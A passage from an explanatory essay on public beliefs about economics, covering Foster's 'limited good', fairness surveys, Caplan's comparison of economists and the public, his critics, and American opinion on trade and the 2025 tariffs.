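It is less clear that the public ever reasoned like Keynes. He quoted the economic historian Eli Heckscher, who had called the "fear of goods" the most natural attitude of the "natural man" in an economy that uses money. Keynes wrote that the free-trade economists had managed to overcome this man's beliefs "and, at the same time, to be wrong". Some of the fear did come from experience. In 1621 Sir Edwin Sandys told the House of Commons that looms were standing idle for lack of money. But Keynes conceded that the mercantilists may have found good rules without understanding why they worked, and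 his evidence came mostly from merchants, officials and members of parliament rather than ordinary people. His argument justifies fearing imports in a slump, but a voter who fears them just as much in a boom has some other reason.

### Foster's village

By contrast, George Foster, an anthropologist at Berkeley, drew on detailed knowledge of a few hundred families. From 1945 he studied Tzintzuntzan, a village on Lake Pátzcuaro in western Mexico, where many people made pottery and others farmed or fished. In *Peasant Society and the Image of Limited Good* (1965) he argued that peasants there and in much of the world behave as if all good things, including land, money, health, friendship, honour and love, exist in a fixed supply that is never enough. If the supply is fixed, nobody can have more unless somebody else has less.

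Foster inferred the villagers' belief that wealth was fixed from what they did, not from asking them about it. He thought they held the idea without putting it into words. Families who prospered hid it, and those who could not might sponsor an expensive religious festival, which used up the money and restored their good name. People gossiped about neighbours who got ahead, and avoided positions of leadership for fear of what others would say. When a man became rich for no visible reason, villagers often said he had found buried treasure. Foster thought such tales were popular because they explained how someone could become rich without robbing his neighbours. Villagers also seemed to resent money less when it plainly came from outside the village, such as wages from farm work in the United States.

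Foster thought that a villager in Tzintzuntzan who believed he could get ahead only at someone else's expense was close to the truth. The village had little land and old techniques, and working harder added little to what a family earned. This explanation ties zero-sum belief to an economy with little growth, a connection that economists have since tested in a large survey of Americans. It also implies that the belief becomes mistaken if the economy starts to grow.

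However, exchange can benefit both sides even when the total amount of goods stays the same, as the sale of Ann's bicycle did. So Foster's villagers could have been wrong about trade even if they were nearly right about land. But Foster was describing how they thought about getting rich, and the potters, who lived by selling their pots, presumably knew that a sale could be worth making.

*American Anthropologist*, which had published the article, printed several comments on it the next year, among them Piker's *The Image Of Limited Good* (1966). One common objection was that Foster's argument was circular, because he inferred the image from envy and concealment and then used it to explain them. He defended the image as a model made by the observer, to be judged by whether it made sense of many kinds of behaviour and predicted more. The lower resentment of money from abroad is a fairly good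 example of such a prediction, because envy alone would give no reason to expect it.

In his 1972 article "Limited Good or Limited Goods", James Acheson, who had worked in another village in the same region, described people who took up furniture-making when there was money in it. He argued that villagers elsewhere stayed poor because they lacked opportunities, whatever they thought about wealth. Foster replied in 1974. Their views were closer than the exchange suggests, since Foster had written in 1965 that peasants soon show initiative once they see that it pays and that their neighbours will not punish them for it. They still disagreed about whether the image of limited good held people back when they had opportunities.

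James Gregory suggested in 1975, drawing on a Maya village in Belize, that villagers expect anyone who has more to share it. If so, a man may hide his money because his neighbours would ask for some, and they may resent him for keeping it, even if nobody believes that his gain was their loss. Watching villagers from outside may therefore not be enough to tell whether they are applying a moral rule, as Gregory suggested, or acting on a belief about where wealth comes from, as in Foster's account.

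### What Canadians called fair

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economists Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked people mainly what they thought was fair, rather than what they thought was true. Between May 1984 and July 1985, their interviewers telephoned randomly chosen residents of Toronto and Vancouver and described something a firm had done. In the most famous example, a hardware store that had been selling snow shovels for $15 raised the price to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986) reported that 82% of the 107 respondents called the rise unfair.

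Many of the stories came in two versions, and the researchers never put both to the same person.

| What the firm does | Called it unfair |
|---|---|
| A shop cuts an employee's pay from $9 to $7 an hour because others now work for $7 | 83% |
| The employee leaves, and the shop pays his replacement $7 | 27% |
| A profitable company cuts wages by 5% when many people are out of work | 77% |
| A company that is losing money makes the same cut | 32% |
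| A store auctions its last Cabbage Patch doll, a popular toy, before Christmas | 74% |
| The store does the same but gives the money to UNICEF | 21% |

Kahneman and his co-authors thought people followed a fairly simple rule. Customers and workers are entitled to the price or wage they are used to, and the firm is entitled to its usual profit. A firm may raise prices or cut wages to protect that profit, but not to increase it. When a grocer paid 30 cents more for each lettuce and charged 30 cents more, 79% found this acceptable. Under the rule, a firm may also keep any savings. When a factory's costs fell by $20 a table and it did not lower its price, 53% found this acceptable.

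In one story, a tenant on a fixed income would have to move if the rent went up. Three-quarters of these people still found it acceptable for the landlord to raise it enough to cover his increased costs. They did not simply side with whoever was poorer, which is how Caplan says people judge payments they take for mere transfers. They also did not regard profit as theft, as one might expect if they thought all exchange was zero-sum.

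The shovel answers are a moral judgement. Raising the price after the storm cannot give the store more shovels that morning, but it may leave some for the people who want them most, and it gives the store a reason to stock more next winter. Someone who called the higher price unfair might have known all this and still thought it wrong to profit from a blizzard, or might never have thought of these effects. The researchers called their approach "purely descriptive" and did not say whether the public's rules were good ones.

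The answers to one pair of stories come closer to showing a mistake. When a company cut pay by 7% at a time of no inflation, 62% called it unfair. When a company raised pay by 5% while prices rose by 12%, only 22% did, though the workers' pay bought about 6% less than before. Economists call this money illusion, and Smith found a similar confusion of money with what it buys in the mercantilists. But even here a respondent might think that an employer must not go back on an agreed wage and has no duty to make up for inflation.

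The researchers also asked some people for predictions, which can be true or false. In one story a gardener, Mr. Green, pays his two workers $7 an hour and learns that equally good workers would do the job for $6. If his business was doing well, 25% said it would be fair for him to replace his workers or bargain down their pay, and 49% predicted that he would try to cut his labour costs. If it was doing badly, the figures were 67% and 75%. So people expected Mr. Green to be somewhat less fair than he should be, but still to treat his workers better when business was good.

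Real firms sometimes behave like this. During a petrol shortage on the American west coast in 1920, Standard Oil of California rationed its customers instead of raising prices, although no law stopped it from raising them. Its internal documents show that its managers worried about appearing fair. A simple economic model in which firms charge whatever the market will bear would have wrongly predicted a price rise, while the people polled by telephone might well have predicted what happened.

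### Moscow and New York

Kahneman's respondents had spent their lives in a market economy, whereas people in Moscow had lived under central planning for about sixty years. At the end of the 1980s, many observers doubted that Muscovites would understand or tolerate markets. In May 1990 the American economist Robert Shiller and two Soviet colleagues, Maxim Boycko and Vladimir Korobov, had interviewers telephone random samples of people in Moscow and New York with identical questions. In both cities, about two-thirds said it was not fair for flower sellers to raise their prices on a holiday, when many people want flowers.

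Shiller, Boycko and Korobov (1991) reported in *Popular Attitudes toward Free Markets* that Muscovites were a little less willing to accept payment as a way of solving personal problems, and felt less warmly towards business. But the two groups had similar attitudes to fairness and income inequality. According to Shiller and colleagues' 1990 working paper, the groups also differed little in how important they thought material incentives were for hard work, or in how well they understood how markets work.

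The flower question, like the shovel question, asks for a moral judgement. Muscovites in 1990 had a great deal of experience with low prices, shortages and queues, yet they objected to the higher price about as often as New Yorkers did. Perhaps they never connected the queues with the low prices, or perhaps they did and preferred to queue; the answers are consistent with both explanations.

The questions about how markets work do test beliefs, but understanding may have been equally poor in both cities, so comparing them doesn't show whether either group was right. The comparison is better evidence about where the attitudes come from. If Muscovites had learned their dislike of price rises from Soviet schools and newspapers, New Yorkers should have shared much less of it. Two cities are a small sample, but other researchers repeated the survey in Tehran in 1994. Their paper, *Popular Attitudes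 Toward Free Markets in Iran, the Former Soviet Union* (1995), found that people in Tehran held views like those of Americans and Russians on whether profiteering is fair and whether incentives matter.

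## The 1996 survey of Americans and economists

Newcomb described a disagreement between economists and the public without surveying either side. By the late 1970s pollsters were surveying both, but separately. In figures that Caplan quotes, about 93% of economists in 2000 agreed, some with provisos, that tariffs and import quotas usually make a society worse off. In 2002 only 38% of Americans sided with people who wanted to end tariffs, while 50% sided with people who thought them necessary. The public's question mentioned protecting manufacturing jobs and the economists' question did not, so the difference in wording could explain some or all of the gap.

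In the summer of 1996 the *Washington Post*, the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health-policy charity, and Harvard University put many of the same questions to the American public and to economists. Interviewers telephoned 1,511 randomly chosen American adults (Caplan counts 1,510) and 250 randomly chosen members of the American Economic Association. The economists all had doctorates, worked full-time as economists and gave domestic economic policy as a specialty. The *Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy* (1996) reports a margin of error of 3 percentage points for the public and 7 for the economists.

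Caplan (2001), in *What Makes People Think like Economists?*, compared the public sample with official statistics. It was close to the adult population in age, income and party, but was somewhat better educated and had too few black and Hispanic people. The economists were 95% male. Inflation was 3% and unemployment about 5.5% in 1996, both fairly ordinary, so the answers do not reflect a slump or a boom.

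### Where the two groups disagreed

| | Public | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Trade agreements have cost the US jobs | 54% | 5% |
| Gasoline prices rose because oil companies wanted more profit | 73% | 8% |
| Technology displacing workers is a major reason the economy is not doing better | 46% | 2% |
| High spending on foreign aid is a major reason the economy is not doing better | 66% | 1% |

These gaps run from 44 to 65 percentage points, so sampling error cannot explain them. The wording might explain part of the last two, because "major reason" is vague and economists may use the word "major" more sparingly than other people. Caplan answers that people also get numbers wrong when pollsters ask for them. In another poll from the same period, 41% of Americans picked foreign aid as one of the two largest items in a list of six federal programmes. It was the smallest, at 1.2% of the budget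 in 1993. Social Security was the largest, at 21.6%, but only 14% picked it. In the 1996 survey itself, half the public guessed that at least 11% of Americans were unemployed, about twice the true figure.

The budget figures show that people overestimated spending on foreign aid. Someone who believes that it is among the government's largest expenses can reasonably conclude that it holds the economy back. Caplan concedes that economists would also call it a serious drain if the country spent fifty times as much on it. Foreign aid produced the widest gap in the survey by Caplan's figures, but much of that gap may come from a mistake about the amount spent rather than about how the economy works.

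The list of possible reasons also tended to make the public look more worried than any other group, because it was made up of popular complaints. The survey's designers chose 18 of the reasons that came up most often in almost two decades of opinion polls. Caplan takes this as a sign that they were not looking for disagreements, and they probably weren't. Economists were more worried than the public about slow growth in business productivity, which 53% of economists and 34% of the public called a major reason. If the list had been made up of economists' own complaints, they might have seemed the more worried group more often.

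The two groups agreed a little about which of the 18 problems were worse. In a later post, *A Deeper Look at Economic Bias*, Caplan compared their average ratings and found a correlation of 0.30, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The correlation turned slightly negative when he included all 37 questions he uses to compare the groups. The second figure means less because those questions have different sets of answers, and it would change if he numbered the answers to some questions in reverse order.

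### Answers that spoil a simple story

Most of the public agreed with economists that trade agreements and more technology in the workplace were good for the economy, so lay people did not simply fear trade and machines. When interviewers asked whether various things were good or bad for the economy, 55% of the public said trade agreements were good, and 70% said the same of workplace technology. Among economists, the figures were 89% and 97%.

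Since 55% called trade agreements good for the economy and 54% said they had cost jobs, at least 9% of the public must have said both. These people could consistently have said both if they thought cheaper goods were worth some lost jobs, which is close to what many economists would tell them. Half of the economists said that trade agreements create jobs, but 42% said the agreements had made little difference. The second answer is probably the better textbook one, since trade mainly changes which jobs people do.

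The public also seems to apply the fixed-jobs belief selectively. If the number of jobs were fixed, a woman who took up paid work would take someone's job just as an immigrant would. Yet 54% of the public said it was good for the economy that more women were entering the workforce, and only 9% said it was bad. When asked about immigrants, 47% said that having too many was a major reason the economy was not doing better, compared with 1% of economists. Caplan suspects that people were too embarrassed to complain about women taking men's jobs. Or perhaps most people thought of jobs as fixed only when the newcomer was a foreigner, or objected to immigrants for reasons unrelated to jobs.

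Economists were more concerned than the public about inequality and less concerned about taxes and regulation. When interviewers asked for the country's two most important economic problems, 62% of economists named the gap between rich and poor, compared with 40% of the public. Economists were also more likely to say that the gap had grown over twenty years, by 86% to 73%. Only 18% of economists, compared with 61% of the public, said that high taxes were a major reason for the economy's shortcomings, and fewer economists thought tax cuts would be good for the economy. On regulation, 23% of economists and 42% of the public said that government regulation of business was a major problem.

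The public and economists gave identical average answers on how much a president can improve the economy, which Caplan calls a rare point of agreement, but the answers were distributed differently. Among the public, 31% said that a good president can do a lot, 29% a little, and 39% that the economy is mostly beyond his control. Among economists, 63% chose "a little". The averages match because the public's two extremes balance.

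### Caplan's four biases

Caplan sorts most of the disagreements into four biases. He defines anti-market bias as a tendency to underestimate the economic benefits of the market mechanism, and his best example is the gasoline question. Most economists (85%) attributed the price rise to supply and demand. Caplan asks why gasoline ever gets cheaper if greed sets the price, since oil companies presumably do not become less greedy. This is a good objection to explaining price changes by greed. The question was a little unfair, though, because supply and demand work through companies that want more profit, and few economists or members of the public volunteered that the answer was both. Caplan also cites the finding that 46% of the public, but 4% of economists, believed high business profits were a major reason the economy was not doing better. The public guessed, on average, that large corporations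 make a 47% profit. Caplan considers this a wild overestimate, though the interviewers did not say whether they meant a percentage of sales or of the money invested.

Anti-foreign bias is a tendency to underestimate the benefits of dealing with foreigners. As evidence, Caplan cites the answers on foreign aid and immigrants, and the 68% of the public who said that companies sending jobs overseas were a major reason for the economy's troubles. Only 6% of economists agreed. Make-work bias, a tendency to underestimate the benefits of saving labour, appears in the answers about machines and about downsizing, the term for staff cuts at large companies. 59% of the public considered downsizing a major problem, against 5% of economists. More than half the economists thought the recent downsizing was good for the economy.

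Impatience can explain only part of the disagreement between the public and economists. The public may care about the next few years while economists think about the next few decades. A laid-off worker, for example, may oppose downsizing even if he knows it will make the country richer by the time he retires. But when the survey asked whether new technology, foreign competition and downsizing would turn out to be good or bad for the country in twenty years, 93% of economists said good, compared with 43% of the public. Another 31% of the public said bad.

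Caplan's last category, pessimistic bias, means overestimating economic problems and underestimating how well the economy has done and will do. He admits that earlier economists said less about it than about the other biases, and that Bastiat and Newcomb hardly mentioned it. But it was the main finding of the survey's designers. Blendon, Benson and colleagues (1997) reported in *Bridging the Gap between the Public's and Economists' Views of the Economy* that the public had a bleaker view than economists of what had happened to the average family, and was more pessimistic about the next several years. Seventy percent of the public said that average family incomes had fallen behind the cost of living over the previous twenty years, compared with 22% of economists. Seventy-nine percent of the public said that most new jobs were badly paid, compared with 32% of economists.

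The economists were much less sure about wages alone. Asked about the average worker's wages over those twenty years, 42% said wages had fallen behind the cost of living, 38% that they had kept up, and 18% that they had risen faster. Falling behind was also the public's most common answer, at 71%. Caplan points out that wages and family incomes differ, and that the public answered both questions in nearly the same way, perhaps because it did not distinguish them.

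Some of these questions fit more than one bias. The belief that trade agreements destroy jobs could come from distrust of foreigners or from a habit of judging policies by the number of jobs, and Caplan attributes it to both. The four categories are his own, and the survey could have produced these results even if the same people did not hold all four biases.

The interviewers did not ask directly whether both sides gain from a trade, or whether a price affects how much people produce. Caplan thinks that people who object to high executive pay see it as a transfer from the other employees, but the interviewers asked only whether high executive pay was a reason for the economy's troubles. The survey is therefore strong evidence that lay people and economists disagree, but much weaker evidence that zero-sum belief or the wealth-allocation view causes the disagreement. Rubin nevertheless later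 read it as support for his own account.

### What people would think if they knew more

Economists differ from other people in more than their knowledge of economics. In the 1996 survey, 67% of economists said their family's income had risen faster than the cost of living over the previous five years, compared with 14% of the public. A third of the public had been laid off in that time or had an immediate relative who had, about twice the proportion among economists. Perhaps economists were relaxed about downsizing because it had not happened to them. One way to test this would be to compare economists with lay people who have the same incomes, jobs and politics.

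Political scientists, including Scott Althaus, had already developed a method for a similar problem: estimating what voters would prefer if they knew much more about politics. They called these "enlightened preferences". They start with a survey that asks people which policies they favour and tests them on facts, such as how many senators each state has. Next they estimate how preferences vary with knowledge among people of the same income, race and sex. They then predict what each person would favour with a top score on the test and everything else unchanged, and add up the predictions.

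Caplan gives a small example. People rate what they want done about welfare from 0, for drastic cuts, to 10, for drastic increases, and a quarter of the population falls into each of these four groups:

| Average rating | Know little | Know a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Rich | 5 | 3 |
| Poor | 6 | 4 |

The average for everyone is 4.5. Researchers find the enlightened preference by giving rich people who know little the same rating as rich people who know a lot, which is 3, and poor people who know little the same rating as poor people who know a lot, which is 4. The average falls to 3.5. The poor still want more welfare than the rich do, so the method has not just replaced poor people's opinions with rich people's. If knowledge made no difference to what people wanted, or if its effects cancelled out, the average would have stayed at 4.5.

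In Althaus's data, 62% of Americans preferred a strong government to the free market for handling economic problems, and 38% preferred the market. He estimated that if the public were fully informed, 47% would prefer government and 53% the market. On abortion, his estimate moved opinion to the left, raising support for abortion on demand from 46% to 56%. The method assumes that people who know little would, if they learned more, come to think like similar people who know a lot. But people who can name the chief justice may also differ from others in ways such as how much they enjoy politics, and teaching others his name would not remove those differences.

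### Testing for self-interest and ideology

Caplan adapted this method by using a doctorate in economics in place of the test. For each question he turned the answers into numbers. On the list of possible reasons, 0 means "not a reason at all", 1 means a minor reason and 2 a major one. For companies sending jobs overseas, the public's average was 1.59 and the economists' was 0.48. He then used regression, which estimates how answers vary with one trait when the other traits stay the same. His equation was

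rating = constant + b × education + c × economist + effects of other traits

Education runs from 1, for people who left school by the eighth grade, to 7, for postgraduates. "Economist" is 1 for economists and 0 for everyone else. The other traits are income, job security, past and expected growth in income, race, age, sex, party and ideology. For jobs going overseas, Caplan estimated that each step of education lowers the rating by 0.05 (b = −0.05) and that being an economist lowers it by a further 0.87 (c = −0.87).

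The public's average education was 4.54, so an average person who took a doctorate in economics would go up 2.46 steps. If nothing else about him changed, his predicted rating would be

1.59 − (2.46 × 0.05) − 0.87 = 0.60

Caplan calls this the belief of the "Enlightened Public". It is much closer to the economists' 0.48 than to the public's 1.59. The economists' higher incomes, safer jobs, politics and other personal traits account for only 0.12 of the total gap of 1.11.

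Most of the other questions gave similar results. In *Sociotropes, Systematic Bias, and Political Failure* (2002), Caplan reports that being an economist made a statistically significant difference on 31 of the 37 questions when he held respondents' other traits fixed. He estimates that self-interest and ideology together explain at most 20% of the gap, and attributes the rest to economists' greater knowledge.

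Ideology explained even less than self-interest. Caplan (2002), in *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Economics*, found that controlling for party and ideology left the gap between economists and the public unchanged or slightly wider. Conservatism can hardly explain the economists' answers, since they were a little to the left of the public and included twice as many Democrats as Republicans. Controlling for education did narrow the gap, but a large one remained. It was about as wide when Caplan compared economists only with other people who had postgraduate education, so economists were not just giving the answers of highly educated people.

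These tests are good evidence against the simplest suspicion, that economists say whatever suits people with their incomes. But Caplan goes too far when he writes that "economists who drive taxis think like other economists". The survey included only people who worked full-time as economists. Most of them had household incomes above $75,000, while the public's average was between $30,000 and $40,000. His estimate for an economist of ordinary means therefore assumes that income affects economists' answers in the same way as other people's. He found that income made little difference among economists, which supports the assumption, though only over a narrow range of high incomes.

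The regressions also cannot separate what economists learned from what attracted them to economics. Someone who already liked markets at eighteen may have been more likely to study economics. Even if training explained the whole gap, that would not prove the training was right.

### Who agrees with economists

Caplan found that five traits consistently went with answering more like an economist: more education, being male, a recent rise in income, an expected rise in income, and a secure job. Each step up the seven-step education scale had 9% of the effect of being an economist, so going from the bottom to the top had more than half the effect of a doctorate in economics. Finishing college seemed to matter more than the other steps. Being male had 16% of the effect of being an economist.

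Education also had a large effect on answers to particular questions. Among otherwise typical lay people, 69% of those with the least education called excessive immigration a major economic problem, compared with 26% of those with the most. For high business profits, the figures were 65% and 38%. The two exceptions were questions about living standards over the next five years and in the next generation. Economists were more hopeful than the public on both, while educated people and men were less hopeful than others.

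Richer people agreed with economists more often, but mainly because they were better educated. When Caplan compared people with the same education, income made almost no difference. On most of the few questions where it still mattered, richer people agreed with economists slightly less. Conservatives were closer than liberals to economists on nine questions and further away on seven. Economists were less worried about high profits and downsizing than very conservative Republicans were, and less worried about immigration and welfare than very liberal Democrats.

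A separate survey by the economists Alan Blinder and Alan Krueger also found that self-interest mattered little. *What Does the Public Know about Economic Policy, and How Does It Know It?* (2004) reports that ideology had the most influence on people's opinions about issues such as taxes, Social Security and health insurance, measures of self-interest had the least, and knowledge of the economy came in between. But the survey asked what the government should do, and ideology may well matter more for that than for Caplan's questions about how the economy works.

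It is harder to explain why job security and rising income should matter when income does not, and Caplan left the question open. A likely explanation is that people judge the national economy partly by their own recent experience, and a well-paid manager who fears for his job has had a worse year than a clerk who just got a raise. Blendon and colleagues also found that people's sense of their own economic experience led them to a different view of the economy from the one in official statistics. Economists seem to judge the economy partly by their own experience too. They rated its current state more highly than the public did, but the gap on this question shrank until it was no longer statistically significant once Caplan controlled for their secure jobs and growing incomes.

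## Whether the gap shows that the public is wrong

Caplan's comparison shows that economists and other Americans disagree, and that income and politics explain little of the disagreement. To conclude that the public is wrong, he also has to assume that the economists are right. Critics have attacked that assumption since he first made it, and economists have changed their own minds on some of these questions.

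### Whether economists share a bias

Jeffrey Friedman, who edited the journal *Critical Review*, argued in *Irrationality, or Just Plain Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that a doctorate certifies only that someone has absorbed what their teachers believed. He doubted that Caplan would defer to economists trained in the Soviet Union. The philosopher David Estlund worried that experts also differ from other people in race, class, gender and religion, and perhaps in moral outlook.

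Caplan answered part of Estlund's objection well in *Reply to My Critics* (Cato Unbound, 2006). He pointed out that he had controlled for everything on Estlund's list except religion, and that economists were "almost as likely to disagree with rich, white male Americans" as with the average American.

These controls do not resolve Friedman's objection, because every economist in the 1996 survey had been through a graduate programme. If the programmes taught a shared mistake, Caplan's method would count it as knowledge. A Soviet researcher using the same method could have compared Moscow's economists with factory workers, controlled for income and party membership, and reported that an enlightened public would have more faith in central planning. Finding out whether economists are right requires checking their beliefs against what happens when, for example, a government raises a tariff or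 a minimum wage.

### Whether the two groups answered the same question

A voter who says a trade agreement was bad may be thinking of jobs in his town this year, while an economist may be thinking of national income, so both could be right. Sapienza and Zingales (2013), in *Economic Experts versus Average Americans*, looked for misunderstandings of this kind. They took 19 statements that a panel of 41 economists at leading American universities had judged, simplified the wording a little, and put them to representative samples of about 1,000 households between December 2011 and December 2012. (Zingales sat on the panel.) The share of economists who agreed with a statement differed from the share of households by an average of 35 percentage points.

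| Statement, in brief | Public agreeing | Economists agreeing | Economists unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gasoline tax would cut emissions more cheaply than car standards | 23% | 93% | 5% |
| "Buy American" rules help manufacturing employment | 76% | 11% | 31% |
| Americans are better off on average with NAFTA, the trade agreement with Canada and Mexico | 46% | 95% | 5% |
| Gasoline prices change mainly because of market factors | 54% | 92% | 8% |
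| The 2009 stimulus lowered unemployment | 46% | 92% | 3% |
| The benefits of the stimulus will exceed its costs | 43% | 53% | 33% |
| School vouchers would leave most students better off | 56% | 51% | 43% |

Politics explained little of this gap. The economists were more liberal than the public and trusted markets more, so Sapienza and Zingales compared them with Democrats who had at least moderate trust in markets and whose political answers resembled the economists'. The average gap fell only to 30 points.

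The public and the economists tended to be furthest apart where the economists agreed most among themselves. This is partly arithmetic, because if half the public agreed with every statement, the gap would be 50 points whenever economists were unanimous and zero whenever they split evenly. The public's answers on NAFTA, gasoline prices and unemployment were close to an even split, so they could be partly guesses. But the 76% who believed in "Buy American" rules were far from an even split, so if that belief is an error, it is a systematic one.

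The responses to the two statements about the stimulus are the best evidence that economists and the public read the questions differently. Economists gave very different answers on whether the stimulus had lowered unemployment at all and whether it was worth the money, while the public gave almost the same answer to both. Sapienza and Zingales suggest that most people took the statement about unemployment as asking whether the policy was good. That is the more interesting question, since spending $800 billion obviously created at least one job.

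Answers about NAFTA give less support to this explanation. Of the people who thought NAFTA had made the average citizen worse off, 20% said this was because they were worse off themselves, and another 16% said the new jobs were all overseas. So some people answered about their own lives, but most gave other reasons. The gap was also not reliably wider on statements about the average citizen, and in 1996 a wide gap remained when interviewers asked about the country's prospects in twenty years.

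Sapienza and Zingales's preferred explanation is that economists take for granted assumptions that other people doubt. Suppose a gasoline tax costs a driver $300 a year, and stricter standards add $100 a year to the cost of his car. If the government returns $250 of the tax through other tax cuts, the tax costs him only $50, less than the standards. If it keeps the money, he should prefer the standards. People seemed to understand that standards cost something, since 70% expected them to raise car prices. The interviewers asked supporters of standards whether they would switch if the government promised to offset the tax. Only 17% would, and 51% of the others said they did not trust the government to do it.

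That doubt about governments is reasonable, and it explains a good part of the widest gap in the table. It explains less well the belief closest to folk economics, that "Buy American" rules help. People's trust in government hardly predicted their view of the rules, but those who trusted markets less were more likely to think that the rules help. This is closer to what Caplan means by anti-market bias than to a disagreement about hidden assumptions.

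About ten years later, researchers put ten newer statements from the same panel to 100 people recruited online. The Economics Observatory reports an average gap of 25 points. This is 10 points smaller than the earlier gap, but the two are not directly comparable because the topics were different and the researchers left out everyone without an opinion. For example, only about 40 of the 100 people gave an opinion on whether the economy would benefit from a law against excessive prices during market shocks. Of those, 80% thought it would, compared with 7% of economists. Similarly, 66% of the public and 12% of economists thought dominant companies had used their market power to push up inflation. Nearly everyone in both groups agreed that securing supplies of semiconductors should be a national objective.

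The answers about price gouging resemble the Canadians' objections to higher prices for snow shovels, and are ambiguous in the same way. The statement was about whether a ban would help the economy, but respondents could easily have answered whether gouging is wrong. On average, people who rated their own knowledge of economics highly were no closer to the experts' views than other respondents were.

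### Ignorance or bias

Even if the economists are right, the public may not be biased in the ordinary sense of the word. In *Are The Big Four Econ Errors Biases*, the economist Robin Hanson, a colleague of Caplan's, defined an error as any estimate that differs from the truth, and a bias as an error that someone could have avoided with little effort. If Caplan's four patterns came mainly from ignorance of economics, Hanson would rather call them correlated errors.

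Friedman thought the public's views came from ignorance. In 2004 he attended a conference in honour of Peter Bauer, an economist who had argued that foreign aid does harm. The economists there wondered why Scandinavians kept giving it, and suggested unsavoury motives. Friedman asked whether Bauer's work had ever been translated into Finnish, Norwegian or Swedish. He thought most voters had never met the economists' arguments, which were counterintuitive enough that Adam Smith had to discover them. Bennett and Friedman developed this into a long attack on Caplan's book in *The Irrelevance of Economic Theory to Understanding Economic Ignorance* (2008). They argued that people do not choose their ignorance of economic principles, so it is neither rational nor irrational, and that Caplan had no evidence for blaming emotion or ideology.

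Caplan replied that people can sensibly decide not to learn something without knowing much about it, as they do when they delete spam unread. His main argument against Friedman, though, was that someone merely ignorant of trade theory would have no firm opinion about trade and would be grateful for information. Caplan's students instead arrived with confident opinions and often got upset when he questioned them, which reminded him of how people defend their religion. Hanson similarly noticed that his own students readily believed strange claims from physics but resisted ordinary ones from economics. He therefore doubted that ignorance was the main cause, and thought it plausible that people want to believe certain things about society whether or not they are true. Believing that foreigners are out to get us, for instance, makes us look loyal to our own side.

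The students' belief that the ball would follow a curved path is a problem for part of Caplan's argument, because it is hard to see what emotional comfort that belief gives anyone. People can therefore share an error without having a motive for it. Students' anger at economics lectures is better evidence of a motive, but that evidence comes mostly from two professors' memories of their classrooms, and a student may also be angry because the lecture seems to belittle his father's lost job.

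When voters share an error, its cause doesn't affect the result of an election. The cause matters more to anyone hoping to correct the error, because an explanation may persuade someone who has never heard the argument but not someone who doesn't want it to be true.

### American support for trade since 1992

Kiewiet and Mattozzi (2008), in *Voter Rationality and Democratic Government*, objected that Caplan had compared the public's views only with those of economists. They argued that the biases disappear if the test is whether most voters oppose harmful policies, because most voters support free trade. They blamed American protectionism on interest groups.

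This is a fair point about elections, where a majority is enough. But a majority can support trade and still underestimate its benefits, which is all that Caplan's definition of a bias requires. He also answered critics who thought the disagreement was small. He reported in *Critical Review Symposium on My Book* that very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans differed by an average of 0.30 on the 1996 survey's questions, on a scale from 0 to 2, while economists and the public differed by 0.52.

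Whether most Americans support trade depends on the year. Since 1992 the polling company Gallup has asked people whether they see trade mainly as an opportunity for economic growth through exports or as a threat from imports. Gallup (2025) lists the results up to 2025, and Gallup's *Top U.S. Foreign Policy Priority* (2026) adds the latest.

| | Opportunity | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 44% | 48% |
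| May 2000 | 56% | 36% |
| 2008 | 41% | 52% |
| 2016 | 58% | 34% |
| 2020 | 79% | 18% |
| 2024 | 61% | 30% |
| 2025 | 81% | 14% |
| 2026 | 82% | 13% |

Support for trade doubled between 2008 and 2026, and it rose by 20 points in the year to February 2025. A bias fixed by evolution or childhood could hardly have changed that fast. Gallup's *U.S. Views of Foreign Trade Nearly Back to Pre-Trump Levels* (2022) links the low points to recessions and the later swings to the president's party. Between 66% and 78% of Republicans saw trade as an opportunity during Donald Trump's first term, but only 44% did in Joe Biden's first year. By 2026, with Trump back in office, 74% did.

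However, the question itself is mercantilist. Gresser (2022) complained in *PPI's Trade Fact of the Week* that it treats exports as the gain and imports as the danger, which is how newspapers talked about trade in Newcomb's day. Someone who believes that a country gains only by selling more than it buys can call trade an opportunity when he trusts the president to get good terms, and a threat when he doesn't. Gallup thinks such confidence probably explains the Republicans' swings. If so, their answers changed without any change in their theory of trade. Confidence in the president cannot explain why 89% of Democrats called trade an opportunity in 2026, up from 72% in 2022. They may have been reacting against Trump's tariffs.

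People's answers also depend on how specific the question is. *Why Do Economists and the Public Disagree* (Steelman, 2016) reports that in 2016, when 58% saw trade as an opportunity, supporters of higher taxes on Chinese goods outnumbered opponents by more than two to one. Steelman cites an explanation from William Poole, a former president of the St. Louis Federal Reserve, that jobs lost to trade are easy to see, while slightly cheaper goods are not.

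### The tariffs of 2025

When Trump announced tariffs on nearly all imports in April 2025, most people agreed with economists that prices would rise. In a Gallup poll that month, 89% thought the tariffs were likely to make the products they bought more expensive, though respondents were evenly divided over whether manufacturing jobs would return. *How Americans Read Tariff Policy* (Jo, 2026) reports a survey from 11 April 2025 in which 82% expected higher inflation and 63% higher unemployment.

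Few Americans took the old view of the balance of trade either. In YouGov's *Tariffs poll results* (2025), 55% knew that the United States imports more than it exports. According to the Miami Herald, 57% in the same poll thought a trade deficit with a country does not necessarily mean that the trade is unfair, while 22% thought it does. Unfair trade is not the same as unprofitable trade, but these results are probably better than Newcomb would have expected.

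People were much less sure who pays a tariff. In a poll of August 2026, reported in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Before the Midterms* (2026), 41% called tariffs a tax that Americans pay and 40% a fee that foreigners pay. The answer depends on whether foreign sellers cut their prices. If a lamp costs an American importer $100 and the government adds a $10 tariff, Americans pay the full $10 unless the seller accepts less than $100. Fortune's *Trump tariffs will hurt lower income Americans above all economists* (2019) reported that 86% of the Chicago panel of economists expected the cost of that year's tariffs on China to fall mainly on American households.

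Outside evidence seems to support the economists' view that Americans pay most of the cost of the new tariffs. The Fiscal Times' *Americans Are Paying About 90% of the Cost of Trump's Tariffs* (2026) describes several estimates of the share Americans pay, including 96% from the Kiel Institute, a German research centre, and 95% from the Congressional Budget Office. So the 40% who said that foreigners pay were mostly wrong. But by October 2025 the tariffs had raised American prices slightly less than many economists had estimated in the spring, according to the Clark Center's *Tariffs and the Economy* (2025).

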